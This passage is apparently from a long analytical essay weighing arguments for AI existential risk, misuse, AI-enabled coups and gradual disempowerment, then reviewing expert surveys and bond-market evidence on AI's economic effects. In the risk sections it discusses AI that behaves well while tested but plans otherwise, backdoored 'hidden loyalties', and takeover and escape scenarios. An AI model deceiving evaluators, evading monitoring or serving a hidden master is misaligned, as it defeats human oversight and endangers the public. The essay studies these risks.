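Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with how companies make AI. Programmers run a training procedure that adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing the system line by line. Nobody knows what most of the numbers do. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training, and developers can't choose among them by inspecting the numbers.

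Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweet things. Those people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. It would have been hard to predict diet drinks by studying early humans on the savannah. An AI's goals, they argue, could match its training well enough until it had options that training never offered, and then lead to very strange results. The AI could harm people without hating them, because people use land, energy and atoms that would be useful for something else.

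They don't claim to know how such an AI would win. Nobody can predict the moves that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, will play against an amateur, but anyone can predict that it will win. They also stress that developers can test their safety methods on systems too weak to take over, but that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

The argument depends mostly on that last claim, that methods which work on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones. The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce goals its designers would not have guessed. It doesn't show how often this happens, or how badly it turns out, when engineers check the results and try again, as no one did during natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable system might behave well because it can tell that people are testing it. This is a fair point, and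 laboratories can investigate it. But an analogy is weak evidence for the near-certainty expressed in the book's title.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute a different step, doubting that people would hand so much power to a system they couldn't trust. Organisations adopt technology slowly where mistakes would do serious harm, and they usually test it on small jobs first. An AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to ruin the world making paperclips would fail at booking a hotel. Engineers can also limit a system's access, monitor and audit it, and build in automatic cut-offs, so control doesn't depend entirely on giving AI the right goals.

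This is a good answer to the fear of an obtuse AI, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that understands exactly what people want and does it for years while planning something else. Such a system would pass its trial period. Narayanan and Kapoor's other safeguards would still apply, but it is unclear whether monitoring and cut-offs can contain a system much cleverer than the people who designed those safeguards. They also have to work inside the AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else does.

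Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that an AI might choose not to seek power. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he supposes that an AI can gain power only by creating a more powerful AI, which might turn against its creator, just as the first AI might turn against people. He shows that, under some designs, an AI that foresees this risk can decide not to try. The argument wouldn't apply if the AI could improve itself without changing its goals, or if it solved the alignment problem that people hadn't.

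### Multiplying the premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assigned probabilities to the argument's premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021 for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The systems he considers can make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best people at some activities that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They needn't be human-level at everything.

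He breaks the argument into six premises and estimates the chance that each will hold by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones do. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. The right-hand columns show how the total moves if one probability changes by ten percentage points and the others stay put.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
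|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
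| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six change together | | 1.6% | 12.7% |

No single change matters much. But somebody slightly more worried than Carlsmith on every point gets a total nearly eight times as high as somebody slightly less worried on every point, and neither would seem to disagree with him much. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10% in 2022.

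The 5% also accounts for the chance that nobody will be able to build these systems. If people can build them, so that the first premise is left out, the risk is about 8%. That is the figure to compare with other conditional claims, including Yudkowsky and Soares's.

When reviewers put their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises, their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with Soares giving the highest. Splitting the argument into six premises therefore hardly constrains the answer, but it does help people find where they disagree.

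Soares and Yudkowsky also think that this way of arguing makes risks look too small. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". If a forecaster divides any event into enough stages and is reluctant to put any of them near 100%, the product will be small. Forecasters can also forget that each later probability should assume success at the earlier stages. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start. The product also covers only one path to the outcome, when there may be several.

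A long argument can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some estimated the chance of a break, and others the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one. Detail makes a story easier to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a good part of their book to a story about a fictional AI called Sable that escapes and takes over, and readers probably shouldn't treat its vividness as evidence that it is likely.

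An argument can show that a route to catastrophe is coherent, meaning that its steps follow from one another and none contradicts anything we know. That is enough to refute the claim that catastrophe is impossible. But the argument can't show how likely the route is, because the probabilities have to come from somewhere else, and Carlsmith's came from his own judgement. Arguments for the other three routes have the same limit.

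### Misuse, and the danger of weak links

1. AI gives a few people abilities that only a team of experts used to have.
2. Somebody who wants to do enormous harm gets hold of a capable system, by evading its safeguards, stealing it or downloading one that has none.
3. The attackers complete the practical work, such as growing and releasing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid.
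4. The damage spreads faster than anyone can contain it.
5. Civilisation never recovers.

80,000 Hours argues that misuse becomes much more dangerous if automated research lets people develop weapons faster than protections against them. This could happen, but people would also use automated research to develop protections.

Software is a more hopeful case than biology because a company can send a fix to every customer the day it is ready. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional adapted from a Harvard lecture, describes an urgent effort in October 2026 to fix serious flaws that AI systems had found in the internet's infrastructure before criminals could exploit them. Vaccines, by contrast, take time to test, make and distribute, and people have to agree to take them. So an AI equally good at attack and defence could still favour the attacker in biology.

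The weak links that make Jones cautious about growth also give him a further reason to worry. If output depends on every link in a chain, strengthening one link does little good, but breaking one can do great damage. In the weak-link formula, suppose a task accounts for 1% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the task becomes a hundred times more plentiful, total output rises by about 1%, but if it falls to a hundredth of its normal level, total output falls by half. At an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.4% and the loss is 93%.

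The harms could arrive well before most of the benefits, when the world doesn't yet have the wealth or medicine to cope. Abundance requires machines to take over nearly all tasks, but an attacker might need an AI that is superhuman at just one. In Jones's example, somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. That skill alone, even in unlimited supply, would hardly make the country richer.

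The formula describes a chain that nobody repairs, but firms find other suppliers and governments keep reserves, so the loss would usually shrink over time. An attack also depends on a chain of steps. An AI that designs a pathogen perfectly is of limited use to someone who can't grow it, keep it alive or get it out of the building. Weak links therefore protect society from attackers as long as some of those steps remain hard, and controlled tests can help show which ones do.

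Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience. They point out that an AI often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one. A fraudulent email may look exactly like a marketing email, and the AI doesn't have the information that would distinguish them. They would rather strengthen later defences, such as email filters. The equivalent for biology would be screening DNA orders, watching for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. A chain with weak links lacks spare capacity, so this is the right sort of remedy for Jones's problem, though a determined attacker would look for a link that still had none.

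The last step, to existential catastrophe, has the least support. An engineered pandemic might kill more people than any event in history and still leave hundreds of millions alive, with access to written knowledge. Misuse is therefore more likely to cause a catastrophe in Grey and Segerie's sense than an existential one.

### A small group that no longer needs anyone

1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, police, officials and most other workers.
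2. A few people, perhaps the leaders of a government or an AI company, make these systems obey them personally.
3. They use the systems to seize power or to escape the legal limits on the power they have.
4. Nobody whose refusal could stop them is still necessary.
5. They, or their chosen successors, keep power for good.

Would-be dictators have always needed many helpers, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. A workforce of obedient machines would remove that check, as well as the slower check of a general strike.

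*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group or a single leader could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly demand military AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a system, which would then spread to every customer who installed it, including the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else.

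Solving misalignment would address the first route, but it wouldn't help with the third and could make it worse, because the third requires an AI that reliably does whatever its owner wants. Preventing both requires systems that generally obey people but refuse some orders from the people in charge, and somebody has to decide which orders they should refuse.

A coup carried out with AI depends on machines replacing the people who might refuse to take part. Robots are a long way from replacing infantry, so a coup may require AI closer to full human level than misuse does. However, the machines wouldn't have to replace a whole army, because a coup needs only enough force in the capital for a few days and enough surveillance afterwards to find the opposition.

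Slow diffusion is a stronger objection here than against misuse, because armies buy equipment over many years and can inspect it for hidden loyalties. But slow diffusion could also increase the risk, because the few people who have the best systems first would stay ahead of everyone else for longer.

Permanence is again the hardest part of the argument to defend. Dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, his allies deserted him or a foreign power invaded. AI might remove the first two threats, by carrying out a dead founder's wishes and making allies unnecessary. It wouldn't remove the threat from a foreign rival with its own AI, unless the group had already conquered or outgrown all its rivals. A tyranny in one country would be a disaster for its people, but it wouldn't end humanity's control over its future.

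### Losing influence without anybody taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a route with no villain at all, human or artificial, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025):

1. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in firms, governments and the making of culture.
2. Organisations that keep people in charge lose out to organisations that don't.
3. Firms and governments stop depending on people for work, taxes and military service, and so have less reason to serve them.
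4. The remaining means of control, such as votes, property and spending, weaken as AI-run institutions come to shape laws and opinions.
5. People can no longer reverse the change.

Their central idea is that modern institutions treat people fairly well partly because they need them. A government that depends on income tax wants its citizens healthy, educated and employed. Once it can tax machines instead, it has less reason to care about its citizens. Each institution also affects the others. Companies with few employees could lobby for laws that favor such companies, and voters might get most of their political information from systems those companies run.

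*The Silent Consensus*, whose author works at OpenAI, illustrates the second step. Suppose a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people could. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If owners everywhere do the same, the market may gradually come to serve machines more than people. Hyperdimensional calls this the "silent consensus" because people in the industry seldom say it aloud, though many of their plans imply it.

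The fourth step is the most doubtful, because people could lose their economic usefulness and keep their votes. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians still worry about losing their support. Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because their governments need less from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions therefore seem able to survive when a government doesn't depend on its people for money. However, even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and civil servants, so no government has yet been able to do without its people entirely.

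Narayanan and Kapoor expect a large share of human work to shift towards supervising AI, which would keep people in charge. But supervision takes time and money, and if it rarely catches anything, competition will tempt firms to cut it. Laws could require every firm to keep human supervisors, as they require airlines to have pilots, but a country that passed such a law would be at some disadvantage against countries that didn't.

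Acemoglu thinks people can control the direction of technology. He wrote in September 2026 of "distorted intelligence", and he and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies have repeatedly been able to choose between machines that replace workers and machines that make workers more useful. Companies could build AI that helps nurses, teachers and electricians do more. If they are building replacements instead, it is because of their incentives and beliefs, and governments can change incentives.

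Joshua Gans, who answered Acemoglu in an exchange on AI in October 2026, had already questioned this distinction in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023), written with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb. The paper uses the example of London's taxi drivers, who spend years memorising the streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which was bad for the taxi drivers but allowed a great many other people to drive for a living. Its inventors could hardly have known beforehand which category it belonged in.

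Gans and his co-authors are persuasive about tools that do part of a job. Their argument makes Acemoglu's programme harder to carry out, but it doesn't refute his claim that incentives matter. Both arguments weaken as AI approaches human level. An AI that can do everything an electrician does could be sold as an assistant, but the customer would soon notice that the electrician wasn't needed. At that point, the only way to keep people in the job would be to decide that they should have it.

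### When abundance itself is the loss

In October 2026 the columnist Ezra Klein, in *Would You Press This Button?*, asked New York Times readers to imagine an irreversible choice about China, then put AI in China's place. If Americans press a red button, China will race so far ahead in science, industry and wealth that they can barely follow what is happening at the frontier. In return they will be richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and wonderful entertainment, and they may never have to work again.

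Klein criticizes the optimists' own picture of success. He recalls a television interview in which the whistleblower Jacob Coxon, who had come on to warn that AI could kill everyone, interrupted to say that he did believe in the promised utopia, and that it would have no jobs. Klein doubts that jobs would disappear, because people are good at finding things to do. He finds it much easier to imagine people losing control and understanding of the world through the same competitive steps that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if AI remains benevolent throughout.

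Klein takes some of his evidence from the mathematics of electrons in disordered crystals, the field in which his father spent his career. Nobody had any idea how to solve its two central problems until OpenAI's systems solved both in an afternoon. Klein also describes a test in which physicists gave AI systems 50 difficult unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a specialist. The best system solved 98% of them for less than $3 each. The physicists had first given it a lower score because of their own mistakes, which the system correctly identified.

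Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, objects that most people have never been near the frontier of knowledge. They don't understand MRI machines, for example, but society controls those machines through licensing, liability and professional standards. Control therefore depends on institutions rather than on what any one person understands. He also doubts that people must fall behind in understanding. A study of 5.8 million moves by professional Go players found that their decisions improved significantly after AI surpassed them, partly because they began trying new moves.

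Fondacaro is right that control has never required everybody to understand everything, but it has required somebody to understand the system being controlled. Regulators can license an MRI machine because some physicists and engineers can tell when it is faulty, and Klein worries about a world in which nobody can. Go players have learned a great deal from the machines but still lose to them. Fondacaro also relies on institutions to keep control, but in the gradual route to catastrophe, humans lose control of those same institutions.

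Grey and Segerie mention a related danger called "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for a sense of purpose. People might be safe and comfortable but have nothing left to do that mattered. The journalist Kelsey Piper raises a similar worry in her essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, which imagines a world whose GDP has risen a hundredfold or more but in which most people have little to look forward to. Such a world might be disappointing without being an existential catastrophe, as long as people could still change it. Under Klein's bargain they could not, so the bargain would count as an existential catastrophe by the definition used here, even if everyone were rich and contented.

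In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania (2026) tells critics like Piper to stop demanding the impossible. His title is partly right, since no person or government planned the Industrial Revolution and most people who lived through it had no say in it. But factory owners needed workers and states needed soldiers, and over the following century people used that dependence to win higher wages, shorter hours and the vote. If human-level AI ended that dependence, people would have to keep those gains by some other means.

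## What experts forecast and what financial markets imply

Growth models and arguments about risk both depend on assumptions, and people have to judge how likely those assumptions are. Researchers have asked people for their judgements, and have also tried to infer investors' judgements from bond prices, because investors who misjudge the future lose money.

### What economists expect if AI gets there

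Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups about the future of the American economy. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of predicting events unusually well, most of them in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. The survey took about eight hours, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for the study. The results mostly don't make AI look momentous, even though Coefficient Giving also funds a good deal of work on the dangers of AI.

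Everyone gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | Do almost all five-day coding jobs; wash dishes as fast as people; drive anywhere people can | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days; help in any home or factory |
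| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Economists therefore gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with the Chicago Fed and several universities, reports 62% for "AI experts", a group that combines the AI company and policy people. On average, the economists were about as sceptical about AI's abilities as the people who work on it.

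The survey asked what the economy would look like in the rapid scenario, which is close to human-level AI. Few other sources give numbers for what would happen to the economy if AI became that capable. These are the median forecasts of annual GDP growth, overall and in the rapid scenario.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
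| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Annual growth of 3.5% would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. But America grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and no group's median forecast is anywhere near explosive growth.

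The economists expected larger changes in work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that drop, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population. The richest tenth of households own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. Unemployment reaches only 6%, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. The typical household is richer than today, but average life satisfaction falls from 6.7 to 6.5 out of 10.

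These answers are hard to reconcile with the growth models, in which output multiplies many times once machines do nearly everything. The economists' main explanation was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to noticeably raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres.

Slow adoption is a convincing reason for modest growth by 2030, but less so for 2050, because firms would have had twenty years to use machines that could also do much of the work of installing more machines. Some respondents may have imagined a milder future than the scenario described. Those who departed from its wording most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots, which would leave physical work limiting growth. The survey also displayed historical growth figures prominently,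 and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to them.

An economist who saw a 20% chance of human extinction by 2050 could still give a median forecast of 3.5%, because the median would fall within the 80% of outcomes where humanity survives. Some economists did mention existential risk and social collapse as things that might reduce GDP. The economists' ranges were also wide. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

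The sample also has problems. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 (3%) finished the survey. Of the 69 economists in the final sample, just two came from the list of Nobel laureates and other famous names. The rest were younger and more European than the economists invited, although reweighting the answers to correct for experience and geography made little difference. An eight-hour survey on AI presumably attracts people interested in the subject, but it isn't obvious whether that makes their forecasts too high or too low.

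### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

People who expect little from AI might doubt that it will become very capable, or they might think that very capable AI would change the economy only slowly. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of disagreement matters. They combined all the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 into one distribution and worked out where its spread, measured as variance, came from:

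- 78.7% came from individual economists being unsure what would happen within a given scenario.
- 16.1% came from economists expecting different things from the same scenario.
- 4.9% came from individual economists being unsure which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% came from economists giving the scenarios different probabilities.

By far the largest share of the variance comes from uncertainty. Disagreement between people accounts for 16.4%, and almost all of that is about what AI would do to the economy rather than whether it will arrive. The pattern is similar for labour force participation in 2050, where different expectations about the same scenario account for 40% of the variance and different probabilities for the scenarios account for 0.2%.

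This result is important because the debate often focuses on whether human-level AI is coming. If the result is right, economists could agree on that and still disagree nearly as much about growth.

But the 0.3% is tiny partly because these economists thought rapid progress would add so little to growth. Suppose two people agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 20%. Their overall forecasts would differ by 0.1 points. If they agreed instead that it would add 25 points, the same disagreement about probability would put their forecasts 2.5 points apart. The result comes from a group in which almost nobody expects explosive growth, so it can't explain why that group disagrees with people in the AI industry who do.

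The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion about that wider disagreement: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks the two camps mostly share the same economics but expect AI to have different capabilities. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and Acemoglu's is the lowest at 0.07. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within twenty years, and 30 points, from a model by Epoch AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a similar spread, from 0.1 to 30. An economy growing 2% a year would be 22% larger after a decade. With another 30 points of annual growth, it would be sixteen times its original size.

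The numbers in such a list are less comparable than they look, because each assumes a different amount of automation. The Epoch figure comes from a model, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect America to average 30% growth over the next ten years.

The low estimates are also less independent than they might appear, because they share inputs. Acemoglu assumed, based on earlier research, that firms would profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to AI. The IMF's study of Europe used the same 23%, along with nearly the same exposure and cost savings, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model also used the 23%. If that figure is badly wrong, all three estimates will be wrong too. The Bank for International Settlements took its productivity boost partly from Goldman Sachs.

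### What people in the industry expect

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects some of the boldest predictions. Amodei has said that AI could push economic growth to roughly 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas take that to mean 100% growth a year, although an economy can also double over several years.

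The economists Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" about AI and think the explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable guess. They agree with technologists about AI's capabilities but expect a smaller effect on economic growth, which is the kind of disagreement that Karger and colleagues found.

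Anthropic's published scenarios are more cautious than the views of some of its staff. Diane Coyle's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) gives their growth rates as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. In the 15.4% scenario, unemployment is 12%, twice what economists expect under rapid progress, and 18% among people who do cognitive work. Coyle complains that studies of this kind are almost always about how much more AI will let people produce and hardly ever about what people will want it for. Her complaint has some force for the next few years, since a firm won't expand output that nobody buys. It would matter less if AI delivered cures for common diseases, because many people would want them.

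### Why arguing didn't bring the two sides together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts shared their arguments with one another. Participants could win money for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say, but not for agreeing.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' median was still 25%, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

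People with dozens of questions to answer may not have studied the other side's case closely enough, so the institute recruited 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. Over two months, each spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Here too, the groups remained more than a hundredfold apart on the risk, although both thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would exist by then.

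The Asterisk essay, written by a sceptic about explosive growth, attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. A model such as Jones and Tonetti's can produce either ordinary growth or infinite growth, depending on the assumptions. Evidence that weak should change people's minds only a little, so their views depend mostly on what they already believed. Those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of which has to do with AI. Economists have seen many great inventions leave growth at 2%, while AI researchers have repeatedly seen machines do things that people had confidently said they couldn't.

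This seems broadly right, so the number of experts on each side should count for less than usual, but it doesn't follow that the two sides are equally likely to be correct. Strong evidence can still settle the question, and some may arrive soon because the 2030 forecasts are specific enough to check.

### Asking people about extinction

AI Impacts, a small research project in Berkeley, runs the surveys most often cited in headlines. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and it reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

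That date depends heavily on how the question is put. The survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The median for occupations was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the median for tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and the answers should be close.

The extinction questions had a similar problem, which Tversky and Kahneman also found in forecasts about Poland. In one version, the median answer for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. In another, the median answer for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI was 10%. Loss of control is only one way this could happen, so the second probability should be no higher than the first.

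The mean estimates, 16% and 19%, were higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Reports that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or at 16% are therefore both accurate, since the first uses the median and the second uses the mean of the same answers.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. That is respectable for a survey of busy people, but those who were worried or enthusiastic about AI may have replied more often. Being good at training neural networks also doesn't make someone good at estimating the chance of extinction. At most, these surveys show that more than a few researchers fear extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

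About two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Superforecasters are much less worried than AI experts. In the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the experts. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

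The superforecasters have a track record, but it comes from questions about elections, wars and prices that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting whether humanity will survive a century. The experts know more about AI, but many of them chose the field because they already thought it would be enormously important. They were also much more likely than the superforecasters to have attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. These biases affect the forecasts in different directions, and averaging the two groups' forecasts wouldn't remove them.

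People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. Ezra Karger has described an experiment in which college graduates estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Those who answered in percentages typically said a few per cent. Others saw the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their typical answer was less than one in a million. The answers differed ten-thousandfold depending on the design of the form, so they don't reflect settled opinions.

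### What the public expects

Ordinary Americans are more pessimistic about AI than specialists are, though more about everyday life than about extinction. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults how AI would affect the United States over the next twenty years. 17% expected a positive effect and 35% expected a negative one. Among about a thousand AI experts Pew surveyed separately, 56% expected a positive effect. Nearly two thirds of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

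By contrast, the public sample in Karger and colleagues expected faster growth than economists did in the rapid scenario, and a smaller fall in labour force participation, to 57.7% by 2050. Its members came from an online panel and spent hours on background material, so they may no longer have been typical of the public when they answered. The two surveys also asked different questions. Someone can expect the economy to grow quickly and still think AI will be bad for the country, especially if the gains go to other people.

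### What interest rates can reveal

Experts can give forecasts without staking money on them, even when they are paid $100 an hour. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at the bond market in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that expecting either abundance or extinction should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

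Suppose people expect to be far richer in ten years. An extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now, so they want to borrow and spend today, and anybody who wants them to save has to offer a higher return. Now suppose they think everyone may be dead in ten years. Savings are no use to the dead, so again they would rather spend today. A standard formula contains both effects:

r = ρ + γg + δ.

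Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth in income they expect and δ is the chance of extinction each year. The number γ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. These examples set ρ at 1% and γ at 1, which means an extra dollar matters half as much to someone whose income has doubled.

| What investors expect | Growth | Chance of extinction each year | Real interest rate |
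|---|---|---|---|
| Little change from trend | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Abundance | 12% | 0% | 13% |
| Serious danger | 2% | 10% | 13% |

The last two rows give the same result, so a very high interest rate would show that investors expected something either wonderful or terrible, but not which. A low rate suggests that they expect neither. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds was around 2% in 2025, far below 13%.

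Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also checked the growth part of the theory against history and found that long-term real interest rates have tended to be higher when and where forecasters expected faster growth. They concluded that financial markets didn't imply a high probability of transformative AI within about thirty years, whether it turned out well or badly.

The words "with any high probability" matter because a smaller risk would hardly change the annual return. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect on a bond that pays out in thirty years, the bond loses only 10% of its value, spread over thirty years. Starting from a real rate of 3%, yields would rise by these amounts.

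| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in ten-year yield | Rise in thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 7.4 points | 2.4 points |

The calculation for abundance gives a similar result. If there were a 50% chance that everyone would be ten times richer in ten years than otherwise, the ten-year yield would rise by about 6.3 percentage points.

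Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't widely believe there is a 50% chance of a transformation within a decade, but almost no evidence against a 5% or 10% chance of extinction by the middle of the century. Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move long-term yields by half a point, so the small effect of such a risk would be hard to detect. Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% by 2070 and the typical answer to the AI Impacts survey would both be compatible with current bond yields.

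Bond prices could also be a poor guide to what investors believe. A fund manager who expects extinction can bet on rising interest rates, but the bet pays only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the money. If the gains from AI were not widely shared, workers who feared for their wages might save more, which would push rates down even as growth accelerated. And investors may not have thought very hard about human-level AI, since they have as little experience of it as everybody else.

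Share prices don't clearly show whether investors expect faster growth. Faster growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel for the market as a whole. A soaring share price for one AI company may mean only that investors expect it to take business from others.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi infer that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes less likely, including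 both extinction and an end to scarcity.

The result is surprising, but a release moves prices only to the extent that it differs from what investors expected. If investors had expected an even better model, yields could fall even though they still gave transformative AI a good chance. There were also few major releases in those two years, and inflation reports and central bank decisions moved yields in the surrounding weeks. Even if the releases did cause the fall, it could mean that investors had become either less hopeful or less afraid.

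## How predictable AI progress has been

Nobody can check forecasts about human-level AI yet, but the deadlines for dozens of smaller AI forecasts have passed. Those results help test the common claim that AI is among the most dynamic and unpredictable technologies.

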